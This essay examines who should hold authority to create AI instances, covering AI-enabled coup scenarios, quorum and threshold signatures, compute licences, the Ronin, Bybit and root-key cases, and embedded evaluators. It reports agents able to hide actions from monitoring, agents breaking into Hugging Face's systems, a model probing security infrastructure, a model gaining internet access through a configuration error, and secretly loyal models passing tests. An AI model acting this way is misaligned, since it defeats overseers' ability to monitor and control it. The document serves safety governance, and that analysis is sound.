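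An audit after the fact might not catch this, because auditors rely on records of what the agents did. The safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found a flaw at OpenAI that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told them it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

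An AI system that can only refuse requests is much less dangerous than one that can also approve them. Blycha and colleagues take this approach to automated escalation. Such a system could still leave some teams short of instances by refusing their requests more often than others'.

### AI-enabled coups

Deliberate abuse has the highest stakes. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how one person or a small group could use AI to seize control of a state, even an established democracy. They think the most likely culprits are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials. Their argument depends on AI surpassing the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and cyberattack, which the systems of early 2025 were far from doing.

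Their central claim is that a leader who can replace soldiers, officials and workers with AI no longer has to win their support. Even dictators need these people, who can refuse to cooperate. Soldiers often decline to take part in coups. In 1973 the two most senior officials of the US Justice Department left their posts rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon. Strikes stop being effective once AI does the work. An AI worker could also work all 8,760 hours of the year, nearly five times as many as the average American employee.

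Forethought sets out three ways in which AI could help a small group to take power.

- Leaders could deploy an AI workforce that is loyal to them personally. An army might, for example, train its robots to obey both the law and the head of state without specifying which comes first.
- AI systems could have secret loyalties. They would appear to serve an institution while working for somebody else, much as a human spy does.
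- A few people could have exclusive access to the most capable AI, or to enough compute to get the most out of it. They could use it to plan, persuade, hack and design weapons on a scale that nobody else could match.

These problems can reinforce one another. Suppose the head of an AI company replaces its senior engineers with AI systems that follow any lawful instruction, then tells them to make the next model secretly loyal, which may be unethical without being illegal. No human engineer is there to object or tell a journalist. That model helps build its successors and passes the secret loyalty on to them, and eventually the army buys a system that has it too.

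The proposed safeguards are meant to restore the checks that human staff now provide. Forethought recommends that AI companies log what their staff do with AI, review the logs, and keep different human teams in charge of different stages of development even after AI can do all the work. Security should hold against even the most senior executives, which few ordinary security systems are designed to do.

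Companies should tell trusted outsiders in full who is using AI, for what purpose and with how much compute, and give the public an edited version. Projects that need a lot of compute should require deeper review and approval from more people. No team or small group of executives should have much more powerful AI for research than everyone else, whether through better models or more compute. This last recommendation would effectively limit how concentrated the authority to create AI instances can become.

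### Which steps need creation authority

Dividing creation authority would block some of these routes to power much better than others. Forethought does not sort its scenarios this way, but they fall into fairly clear groups.

| Step | Does the plotter need authority over many instances? | Does the plotter need control of the model's behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing staff with loyal AI | Yes | Yes |
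| Training a secretly loyal model | Not necessarily, but training takes compute | Yes |
| Spreading that model through an army | No, because the army starts the instances itself | Yes, from the earlier training |
| Gaining a decisive lead in strategy or persuasion | Probably | Only if the model would otherwise refuse |
| Hacking military systems | Perhaps only a few | Yes, if safeguards block such requests |
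| Secretly building weapons | Yes, along with factories and materials | Yes |

Secret loyalties are the largest gap in controls on who may create AI instances. Suppose a government requires five officials to approve every large deployment of military AI. A company offers a model that has passed its tests but is secretly loyal to someone plotting to seize power, and all five officials approve it in good faith. The plotter then commands an army of AI instances without ever having had the authority to create them.

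A licence that names the exact model would help only if somebody had properly examined that model. Forethought suggests taking a fingerprint of the weights right after training, so that people can later check whether anyone has altered them. But if the developer put in a secret loyalty during training, the weights would still match the fingerprint.

Dividing the authority to create instances is more useful against a leader who wants to replace staff or keep most of the compute for a private project. Such a leader would have to ask other people for the instances, and they could refuse. This restores a little of the leader's old need for staff cooperation, but a handful of approvers are much easier to bribe, threaten or replace than thousands of employees.

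### Objections to the coup argument

Nobody has carried out an AI-enabled coup of this kind, so the argument rests on scenarios and comparisons with human coups. That makes the size of the risk very hard to judge. Forethought replies that safeguards must be in place before AI is capable enough to help with a coup, and that AI could gain that capability quickly. This is a good reason to adopt easy measures such as logging now, but a weaker reason for measures that would slow research a lot.

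Another objection is that companies and armies will face pressure to make AI obey the law rather than any one leader. Forethought accepts this, and doesn't expect AI to be blindly loyal by default. But leaders have reasons to want obedient systems, and scrutiny tends to weaken in wartime. The law may also be unclear in a crisis, for instance when two branches of government each claim the other is acting illegally.

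Most coups require physical force, which a data centre cannot supply by itself. Forethought points out that past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions and that robots could supply the force. If so, a state could prevent many of the coup scenarios by keeping enough human soldiers or by dividing command of its autonomous weapons. The main exception is a company that secretly builds its own army. This scenario seems the least convincing, because the company would need enormous industrial capacity and the government would have to miss what its factories were making.

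Better tests might also expose secret loyalties. Forethought accepts that detection could keep up with concealment, but worries that auditors would have weaker AI than the company they audit, or too little access to its training data. Whether detection keeps up is mostly a technical question, and it matters a great deal because divided approval does so little against a hidden loyalty.

The most awkward objection to these safeguards is that a leader powerful enough to attempt a coup could remove them first. Forethought replies that a leader cannot cancel some of them alone, such as the terms of a contract between a company and a government. It also argues that many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. The safeguards could plausibly stop an opportunist, but they offer much less protection against a determined founder who also controls the company's board.

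Sharing powerful AI more widely could give terrorists or hostile states access to it. Forethought therefore proposes sharing dangerous capabilities only with several trusted bodies and monitoring how they use them. It also acknowledges that a single national AI project could reduce racing between developers, invest more in safety and better protect its model weights. These benefits are substantial, even if they come with a higher risk of a coup.

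### The case for a single authority

A single actor can respond quickly, and OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident shows the benefit. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then examined each workload before letting it resume. It didn't need a competitor or regulator to agree.

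A joint decision would have been slower and might never have come. If OpenAI had needed Anthropic's consent to pause in August, it might have kept training. Anthropic concluded that month that it would not have to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In September, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman discussed a coordinated pause with his staff, but Siddiqui noted that agreement with rivals might be difficult.

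This is another reason to let one party stop instances even if several must approve them.

If outsiders know who holds the authority, giving it to one person should also make responsibility clear, because that person can't claim to have relied on other approvers after a bad decision. In OpenAI's case, outsiders mostly don't know who the person is.

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run remained on hold. OpenAI seems to have made the decision itself. A White House official said that the company had voluntarily told the administration about its plan to delay Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Altman said the company had paused because capabilities were advancing so quickly, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some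 frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*. Neither statement identifies who inside OpenAI made the decision.

It is equally unclear who decided to restart the large run. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company resumed it on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. Both of the company's posts use "we" and name no person, board or committee as the decision-maker, so they don't show whether the board committee with power over launches had any say. OpenAI wrote the requirements, judged that it had met them and stood to benefit from restarting.

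The restart may still have been justified. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to reach the surrounding security infrastructure 56% of the time when its production safeguards were off. Astra never did, but the run that OpenAI restarted was for future versions of Astra, which might behave differently.

OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company used teams of AI agents to search for other ways out, fixed the weaknesses they found and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. The reports again attribute the decision only to the company. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after training had resumed.

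## Requiring several parties to sign

A company that doesn't want one person to decide when new instances start can give keys to five people and require any three of them to approve. The minimum number of key holders who must approve is called the quorum, written k-of-n, so this company has a 3-of-5 quorum. A thief has to steal three keys instead of one, and the company can still act while two holders are ill or travelling.

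The holders approve by digital signature. Each has a private key, a large secret number, and uses it to compute a signature for a particular file. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature belongs to that file. If somebody later changes a single digit of the file, the check fails.

The file here is a compute licence, a signed permission that expires and states which model may run, how much compute it may use and under what conditions. Either the scheduling software or the chips would block any instance without a valid licence.

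### Splitting a secret

The five holders can each have a key, or they can share one. Sharing a key relies on secret sharing, which divides a secret number among n people so that any k of them can recover it, while k − 1 of them learn nothing about it. The usual method, named after the cryptographer Adi Shamir, hides the secret in a curve.

Suppose the secret is 7 and the company wants a 3-of-5 quorum.

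1. A dealer picks two random numbers, say 3 and 2, and forms the curve y = 7 + 3x + 2x². At x = 0, the curve's height is the secret.
2. The dealer gives each holder one point on the curve. For x = 1 to 5, the heights are 12, 21, 34, 51 and 72.
3. Three points are enough to fix a curve of this kind. If the first three holders meet, they can multiply their heights by known weights and add the results: 3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 1 × 34 = 7. Any other three holders can do the same with different weights.
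4. Two holders cannot recover the secret, because for every possible secret there is a curve that passes through both of their points.

Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around, like the hours on a clock, so that nobody can infer anything about the secret from the size of a share.

Secret sharing protects a key in storage, but not when it is used. The dealer holds the whole secret at the start, and so does any computer that later reassembles it. A company that rebuilt its signing key for every licence would give a thief a new chance to steal it each time.

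Threshold signatures avoid this because the same weights can also combine partial signatures. Suppose, as a toy example, that signing a file means multiplying the file's number by the key. If the key is 7 and the file's number is 10, the correct signature is 70. The first three holders multiply 10 by their own shares and get 120, 210 and 340. Applying the weights to these results gives the correct signature, 3 × 120 − 3 × 210 + 1 × 340 = 70, without anyone computing the key.

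The toy version is insecure because anyone could divide 70 by 10 to find the key. Real schemes use operations that nobody knows how to reverse in a reasonable time. Some also need several rounds of messages between the holders' machines.

IPTF, a group that publishes design guides for institutions using the Ethereum blockchain, describes a full system. The machines generate their shares jointly, so there is no dealer. Software called a policy engine checks each request against the institution's rules. If the request passes, each machine produces its part of the signature, another program combines the parts, and a log records who took part. The machines can also replace their shares from time to time without changing the public key. They must then destroy the old shares, since three of them would still yield the signing key.

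The policy engine needs closer scrutiny than the mathematics. IPTF warns that a faulty or compromised engine can release signatures that break the rules. If the holders' machines automatically sign whatever the engine passes, then whoever controls the engine holds the authority to create instances, and the 3-of-5 quorum adds little protection.

### One signature or several

The company could instead collect three ordinary signatures, each from a different key. The checking software then stores all five public keys and counts how many different holders have signed. If it counted signatures instead, one person could meet the requirement by signing three times.

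Separate signatures show who approved a licence. A threshold signature looks the same whichever three holders produced it, so an investigator has to rely on the log to learn who signed. But the software that checks it needs only one public key, which stays the same when a holder leaves. That would be convenient for chips already installed in data centres.

Dalugoda's *HDP* (2026), a proposed format for recording which human authorised an agent's work, uses separate signatures for joint approval. One person signs a permission, a second person signs another that refers to the first, and the verifier checks both signatures and the link between them.

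Separate signatures seem better for a small group that approves a few licences a day, because the company will want to know who gave a bad approval. Threshold signatures make more sense where the checker can hold only one key or the holders change often. A sufficiently powerful future quantum computer would break the common threshold schemes, and IPTF advises institutions to plan their replacement. It would also break common ordinary signatures, but replacements for those are further along.

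### What the licence must fix

Suppose three holders approve the use of 500 accelerators for a week to test medical software. At the earlier rate of 20 instances per accelerator, these could run 10,000 instances. The licence needs at least seven fields, each of which closes a different loophole.

| Field | Value in the example | What someone gains if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Model identity | A fingerprint of the approved weights | The operator can load a more capable model, or a version without safeguards |
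| Compute | 500 accelerators | The operator can give each of the 10,000 instances a whole accelerator, using 20 times the intended hardware |
| Number of instances | 10,000 | The operator can halve the compute per instance and run 20,000, which may be more than its staff can supervise |
| Right to create more | None | An agent can start helpers that no holder has considered |
| Purpose | Testing medical software | The operator can have the instances write malware and claim that the licence covered it |
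| Expiry | Noon next Friday | Someone who finds the licence a year later can still use it |
| One-time number | 4471 | Ten data centres can each accept the same licence, for 5,000 accelerators in total |

One signature has to cover all the fields together. If the holders signed each field separately, an operator could combine the compute from one licence with the model from another. In *HDP*, the first signature covers the person's identity, the scope of the permission and its expiry, so changing any of them invalidates the permission.

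The one-time number works only if the checking software keeps a record of the numbers it has already accepted. Ten data centres would need to share that record, or each licence would have to name the one data centre where it is valid. The record stays short because the software can delete the numbers of expired licences.

Dalugoda instead prevents reuse by tying each permission to a single session and making it expire after 24 hours by default. A thief can still use a stolen permission within its original session. That is tolerable for a record of who authorised what, but a compute licence grants a limited amount of compute, and reuse within the session could let an operator use the same allowance of 500 accelerators twice.

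Purpose is the hardest field to enforce. A chip can count its operations but can't distinguish medical software from malware. *HDP* records the purpose as a free-text statement and leaves other software to judge whether an agent's actions fit it. The field is mainly useful to auditors, who can compare it with what the instances did.

*HDP* has an optional limit on how many times agents may pass a task along, and a careless programmer might treat a missing limit as no limit. If a compute licence doesn't specify whether instances may create others, the default should be that they may not.

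### The arithmetic of a quorum

Suppose each of five keys has a 5% chance of falling into an attacker's hands in a given year, and that the five risks are independent. The attacker needs at least three keys. Adding the chances of losing exactly three, four and five gives

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.00116

or about 0.12%, compared with 5% for a single key. The 10 is the number of ways to choose three keys out of five.

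The same method gives the probability that enough holders are available to sign. If each is available 90% of the time, again independently, at least three of the five are available 99.1% of the time.

| Signatures required | Attacker gets enough keys | Enough holders are available |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 22.6% | 99.999% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 99.95% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 99.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 91.9% |
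| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 59.0% |

Accepting any one of five keys is much less secure than having a single key, because an attacker has five chances to steal one. Requiring all five signatures makes theft extremely unlikely, but about 41% of the time the company would be unable to approve anything. Three or four signatures look reasonable on these assumptions.

Requiring more than half the holders to sign also makes conflicting licences easier to catch. Under a 2-of-5 rule, two separate pairs of holders could each approve a licence that uses the whole remaining budget. If three must sign, any two signing groups share at least one member, who could notice the conflict. The controller still has to reserve the compute, because that member may be careless or dishonest.

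These numbers assume that each key is compromised independently. If one organisation administers three of the five keys, an attacker who breaks into that organisation has a quorum. If the chance of a break-in is 5%, the risk of an unauthorised licence is then at least 5%, which is no better than with a single key and about 43 times the figure in the table. If the organisation administers only two keys, and both are compromised together, the risk is about 0.7%, or about six times the risk with five independent keys.

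Shared administration also reduces availability. If one organisation has three of the five keys, an outage in its systems can block every approval, because the other two holders can't provide the three signatures required.

### The Ronin theft

Ronin is a blockchain that Sky Mavis built for its game Axie Infinity. Players moved money between Ronin and Ethereum through a bridge, and a withdrawal needed signatures from five of nine computers called validators. In March 2022 an attacker obtained five signatures and withdrew 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar.

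According to Sky Mavis' post-mortem, *Back to Building*, the company ran four of the nine validators itself. The attacker deceived an employee and got into the company's systems, which gave access to all four. The fifth signature came from a validator belonging to the Axie DAO, a separate organisation. In November 2021 the DAO had let Sky Mavis sign transactions on its behalf to cope with a surge of users. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission.

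The quorum failed because its keys were not independent, as had been assumed. If nine keys were run separately and each had a 5% chance of compromise, an attacker would have about a 0.003% chance of getting five. With one company running four of the keys, and a 5% chance of a break-in there, the chance rises to 1.1%. The leftover permission raised it to at least 5%, which made the 5-of-9 quorum about as safe as a single key.

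Sky Mavis' *Community Alert* (2022) attributes the theft to the small number of validators, and the company planned to have 21 within three months and eventually more than 100. That diagnosis seems incomplete. More validators help if other people run them, but a company that ran ten of 21, with borrowed authority over an eleventh, could lose a majority in the same way.

Sky Mavis originally required five of the nine validators to sign because some lagged behind the others. It raised the threshold to eight after the theft, presenting the change as a way to prevent further damage in the short term. If each validator independently worked 90% of the time, at least eight would be available to sign only 77% of the time.

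Nobody at Sky Mavis noticed the theft for six days, until a user reported being unable to withdraw 5,000 ether. The company had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals. Similarly, a group that signs compute licences needs somebody outside the quorum to compare the licences issued with the compute in use.

### The Bybit theft

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, lost about $1.5 billion on 21 February 2025 in a theft that the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes to North Korea. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) explains that at least three people had to approve each transfer from the wallet, and that the attackers changed what those people saw. The signers approved what looked like a routine transfer. According to a statement by Bybit (2025), the transaction they signed gave the attackers control of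 the wallet.

The signers used a platform from another company, Safe. DL News reported that the security firm Sygnia concluded the malicious code came from Safe's systems and found no compromise of Bybit's own. Safe confirmed this. The attackers had first broken into a Safe developer's computer, according to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*.

In this case the quorum worked as designed. The required number of people gave valid signatures, and the attackers did not need to steal their keys. But the design assumed that the signers knew what they were signing, and they did not. They all relied on the same interface, so one falsified display misled them all, and a larger quorum using that interface would presumably have been misled too.

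The same could happen with compute licences. Suppose five holders read requests on one dashboard, and an attacker makes it show 500 accelerators when the file specifies 50,000. Three careful people could approve the larger request without noticing. To prevent this, each holder should open the file on a separate device, with software from different suppliers, and check the fields there before signing.

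A compute licence is short enough for its seven fields to fit on a small screen. Most of them are easy to read, but the model's fingerprint is a long string of characters that nobody will compare by eye. The device should look up the fingerprint in its own list of approved models and show the model's name.

### Three to start, one to stop

Starting new instances should normally require a quorum, and stopping them only one holder of the authority, because a mistaken stop usually does less harm than a mistaken approval and a joint decision takes longer.

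This rule has a price. If each of five holders has a 2% chance of ordering a mistaken stop on any given day, at least one does so on

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%

of days, or about 35 days a year. Requiring two holders would reduce this to about 0.4%, between one and two days a year, provided that their mistakes are independent. But a holder who was right and alone would then be powerless.

A holder could limit the disruption by stopping only one project or one model. The rules could also require all five holders to meet within a few hours of any stop, and three of them could sign a restart at that meeting. If the meeting doesn't happen, the work should not restart automatically, because the holders might be absent for the same reason that one of them ordered the stop.

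A stubborn holder could in effect veto all the company's AI work by responding to every restart with another stop. One remedy is to suspend a holder's power to stop a project once the other holders have reviewed the reasons and overruled the stop. They should restore that power if new evidence appears.

A thief who steals one key can also use it to stop instances. With the earlier figures, the chance that at least one of the five keys is in the wrong hands is 22.6% each year. For research, this risk is worth accepting, because a competitor with one stolen key could interrupt the company's work but could not start an instance.

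### When nobody signs

If the holders don't renew a licence, its instances stop when it expires, even if nobody has noticed a problem. Expiry also limits the damage when a stop order fails to arrive or an attacker has prevented the holders from sending one.

How long a licence should last depends on how reliably the holders can meet. If enough holders are available on 99.1% of days, daily licences would lapse about three days a year. Weekly licences renewed a few days early would almost never lapse by accident, but a bad one could run for a week unless somebody stopped it. Dalugoda suggests lifetimes of minutes for sensitive uses, which would be impractical if three people had to sign each renewal.

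Holders who are available can still disagree. Under a k-of-n rule, n − k + 1 refusals block an approval, which means three under 3-of-5, two under 4-of-5 and one under 5-of-5. Expiry favours the side that refuses, because existing instances stop if their licences run out before the dispute is settled. Under a 4-of-5 rule, two holders could threaten to let every licence lapse unless the others gave way on something unrelated.

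A deadlock rule could soften this by extending current licences once, at the same level, with no new instances. Holders who think the instances are dangerous would object, with some justification. Each could still use their individual power to stop the instances, but would have to do so openly and explain why.

The internet's root key is an example of how people met a quorum requirement when they could not gather in person. The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses. A security extension, DNSSEC, adds signatures that let computers check that the answers are genuine, and the chain of signatures begins with a single root key. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates these names, manages the key, and its IANA staff hold ceremonies to use it.

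IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven officers to activate the hardware that holds the key. The officers must come from separate organisations with no affiliation to ICANN or to Verisign, which uses the signatures in its daily work on the DNS root. The hardware holds a complete key and the officers only unlock it, so this is not a threshold signature. The key that protects the backup copies does use secret sharing, with a 5-of-7 quorum.

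In February 2020, a faulty safe delayed a root key ceremony (IANA, *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed*, 2020). Staff opened the safe within days (Davies, *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC*, 2020). The quorum arithmetic leaves out shared equipment like this safe, which can block every holder at once if it fails.

The pandemic was a much larger problem. By the end of March some officers had withdrawn and others could not find flights. *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony* (Davies, 2020) reported that IANA did not have high confidence of reaching a normal quorum in April. Holders in different countries are harder to rob or coerce together, but a travel ban keeps most of them away at the same time. If such an event had a 2% chance of keeping everyone away, the 99.1% availability of a 3-of-5 quorum would fall to about 97.2%.

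Failure would have been serious. Without new signatures, DNSSEC checks would have started to fail in July 2020. ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020), a resolution of its board, sets out four options in order of preference:

- hold the ceremony as planned;
- hold it with officers based in the United States, of whom there were exactly three for that site;
- hold it with staff near Los Angeles and without the required officers in the room;
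- suspend signing and ask operators everywhere to turn off the checks.

The president of ICANN's affiliate PTI could decide to move to the second option, ICANN's president to the third, and only ICANN's board to the last.

ICANN used a version of the third option on 23 April. According to ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19*, the officers passed the items they held to different ICANN employees and took part remotely, while seven people attended in person. Anyone could watch online. IANA's official record, *Root KSK Ceremony 41* (2020), lists signed keys for three quarters instead of the usual one, so ICANN did not need another ceremony that year.

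So the emergency arrangements worked, although the assumption that enough officers would be able to travel proved wrong. But ICANN gave up some of the independence that the quorum was meant to provide, because its own employees now held all the participating officers' items. To make up for this, it relied on an outside auditor, remote officers and a public broadcast. That seems a reasonable compromise for one ceremony, given the alternative, but it would be a bad permanent arrangement.

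Emergency powers over AI instances should be even narrower. A small group might be allowed to extend existing licences for a few days when the quorum can't meet, but not to raise the ceiling, approve a new model or start more instances, because an attacker who could create instances through the emergency procedure wouldn't need the quorum. The power should also expire automatically. The permission that Ronin's attackers exploited began as a temporary measure for a busy period, but was still active three months after that period ended.

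### More requests than reviewers

IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* lists about four ceremonies a year for the DNS root key, but a company with tens of thousands of agents could face four requests to create new instances every few seconds.

Suppose 30,000 agents, roughly the number Anthropic had at work at any one time in August, each ask for one new instance a day. A 3-of-5 quorum would then require 90,000 reviews a day. If the five holders did nothing else for eight hours, they would have 1.6 seconds for each review. At a more realistic two minutes per review, they could approve 400 requests a day, and the company would need 375 holders to approve all 30,000.

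In practice the holders would start to skim, and the quorum would then provide very little protection. Suppose that the requester may ask all five holders, and that each holder who reads a harmful request properly has an 80% chance of recognising the harm. The request gets three signatures if at least three holders miss the harm, which happens about 6% of the time. If skimming cuts each holder's chance of recognising the harm to 20%, the request gets through about 94% of the time.

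Those figures depend on holders judging independently, but each may read less carefully because two others also have to sign. A harmful request is also more likely to be approved if the requester can go from one holder to the next until three agree. If a refusal by any of the first three holders sent the request to a discussion, a harmful request would avoid that discussion only 0.8% of the time if holders read carefully, but 51% of the time if they skimmed. Holders would therefore still need enough time to read each request carefully.

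Approving instances in bounded batches gives the holders that time. They sign a licence that allows one project to start up to 1,500 instances of a named model, for a named purpose, within a fixed amount of compute. The controller then starts each instance without further approval and refuses the 1,501st. This turns the 30,000 daily requests into 20 batches, so the same five holders have 40 minutes to review each batch.

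The root-key ceremonies already work this way. A month or two before each ceremony, Verisign prepares one file with all the keys that need signatures for the next quarter, according to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023). One ceremony covers three months of daily use. But IANA doesn't allow any signature to be valid for more than 21 days, so the batch consists of several shorter permissions.

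Holders of creation authority could likewise approve a month of work in one meeting and sign 30 licences, each valid for one day. A custodian outside the project would release them one at a time. If something went wrong on the tenth day, the custodian could withhold the other 20. In 2020, ICANN similarly kept the extra signatures and released them on the normal schedule. The custodian would have to store the unreleased licences securely, though a thief could not use them before their dates.

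When the holders approve instances in batches, nobody checks whether a particular instance is necessary, or whether an agent has given it a task that the holders would have refused. A mistaken approval also affects 1,500 instances instead of one. Smaller batches reduce the damage but require more reviews. At 150 instances per batch, the holders would have four minutes for each review instead of 40.

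The size of a batch could therefore depend on what its instances can do. Signers could approve routine work with a familiar model in large batches, while a new model, internet access or the right to create further instances would need separate approval. A dishonest or careless operator would have a reason to describe unusual work as routine, so somebody would have to check a sample of running instances against the purpose on the licence.

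## Choosing who signs and how their votes count

A company could give all five keys in a 3-of-5 quorum to its own vice-presidents. A thief would still have to steal three keys, but the chief executive could get three signatures by threatening to dismiss anyone who refused. The company therefore has to consider whom each key holder depends on. It also has to decide how to count votes, which is difficult when the voters are thousands of members of the public and harder if some voters are AI instances.

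### Six kinds of key holder

| Holders | What they know | What they want | Who can remove them | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executives | Plans, budgets and rivals' progress | Growth, a lead over rivals and usually a decent safety record | The chief executive or the board | Low, because most depend on the same chief executive |
| Safety staff | How the models behave and where monitoring is weak | Fewer accidents, but also to keep their jobs | Executives | Low |
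| Board committee | Mostly what executives report | To meet their legal duties and satisfy whoever appointed them | Whoever appoints the directors | Moderate, but they rely on executives for information |
| Outside auditors | What the company agrees to show them | Accurate findings, a good reputation and more work | The company, by ending the contract | Moderate, or low if the company is also a client |
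| Regulators | What companies must report and what inspectors find | Public safety and the government's political aims | The government | High from the company, low from the government |
| Affected citizens | How the AI affects them | To protect their own interests, which often conflict | Nobody, unless someone redraws the electorate | High, unless someone buys, misleads or impersonates them |

The people who know most about a company's instances are generally the easiest for it to remove. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed Balesni's account, and outsiders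 can't easily tell who is right. But Balesni also wrote that his former colleagues were now afraid to speak. A key holder with the same fear may sign a licence they would rather refuse.

Directors are harder for executives to dismiss, and the law can set their priorities. When OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions. The most important, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), requires directors to consider only the company's mission in safety and security decisions. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Considering only the mission would be a good duty for a key holder, but it is hard to enforce because a director can nearly always describe a profitable decision as good for the mission. Directors would also depend on the executives who made a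 request for most of their information about it.

A regulator depends on a government and not on the company, so it is a useful check on a reckless company but a poor one on a head of state who wants a loyal AI army.

No single kind of holder is good enough, so the keys should go to a mixture. Suppose the five keys go to the chief executive, the chief scientist, the head of safety, a director and an outside auditor. The chief executive holds one key and can dismiss the chief scientist and the head of safety, and so has influence over three keys, which is a quorum. If a regulator holds the chief scientist's key instead, the chief executive's influence falls to two keys. It rises to three again if the chief executive decides whether to renew the auditor's contract, so the board or the regulator should hire the auditor.

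The company also needs a rule for replacing holders. If an executive could immediately replace a reluctant holder with someone more willing to sign, the quorum would do little to constrain the executive. If the dismissed holder's key lapses and three signatures are still required, the dismissal makes approval slightly harder, but it also removes someone who could have stopped instances without the other holders' agreement. To discourage such dismissals, the company could bar new licences until the other holders have accepted a successor.

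Another option is to require one signature from each of several groups. Suppose the company, its auditors and a regulator each name two holders, and a licence needs one signature from each pair. If each person is available 90% of the time, all three groups can sign 97% of the time, compared with 99.1% for an ordinary 3-of-5 quorum. If each key has a 5% annual risk of being compromised, the chance that an attacker gets one key from every group is about 0.09%, compared with 0.12% for getting three keys in the 3-of-5 quorum. More importantly, an attacker who breaks into one organisation, or frightens everyone in it, can't produce a valid licence. However, any group can block a licence by refusing to sign.

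### Inspecting is not refusing

An auditor with a right to inspect can discover that a company is running 400,000 instances when it reported 200,000. To prevent the extra instances from being created, someone outside the company needs a right to refuse them. In a signing scheme, that means holding a key that the licence requires to be valid. The commitments that leading American AI companies made in autumn 2026 are almost entirely about inspection.

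In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company with access like an employee's. Altman promised the same for OpenAI. On 29 September, executives of both companies and of Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), they agreed to monitor their systems' capabilities and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. These steps are voluntary, and agreeing to work with an auditor doesn't give the auditor power to stop anything.

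Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before would control their own methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it would redact confidential information but did not want to approve the full text. The details that would help a rival are often the ones a reader needs to judge the risk, as with the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's review.

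Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. By that standard, Faculty looks like a weak candidate for a key, however good its staff are.

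OpenAI named four assessors in November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

- Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, will examine whether models could work covertly against their developers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six people will work inside OpenAI for four months.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
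- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI linking the assessors' work to its commitments under the White House accord. The assessors can see some unreleased models, training data and monitoring records, but they have much less access than employees have. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that they can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive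 conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can often approve the individual members of an assessment team. The magazine isn't a neutral observer, because its parent organisation has sued OpenAI. METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment than OpenAI agreed to, as OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote.

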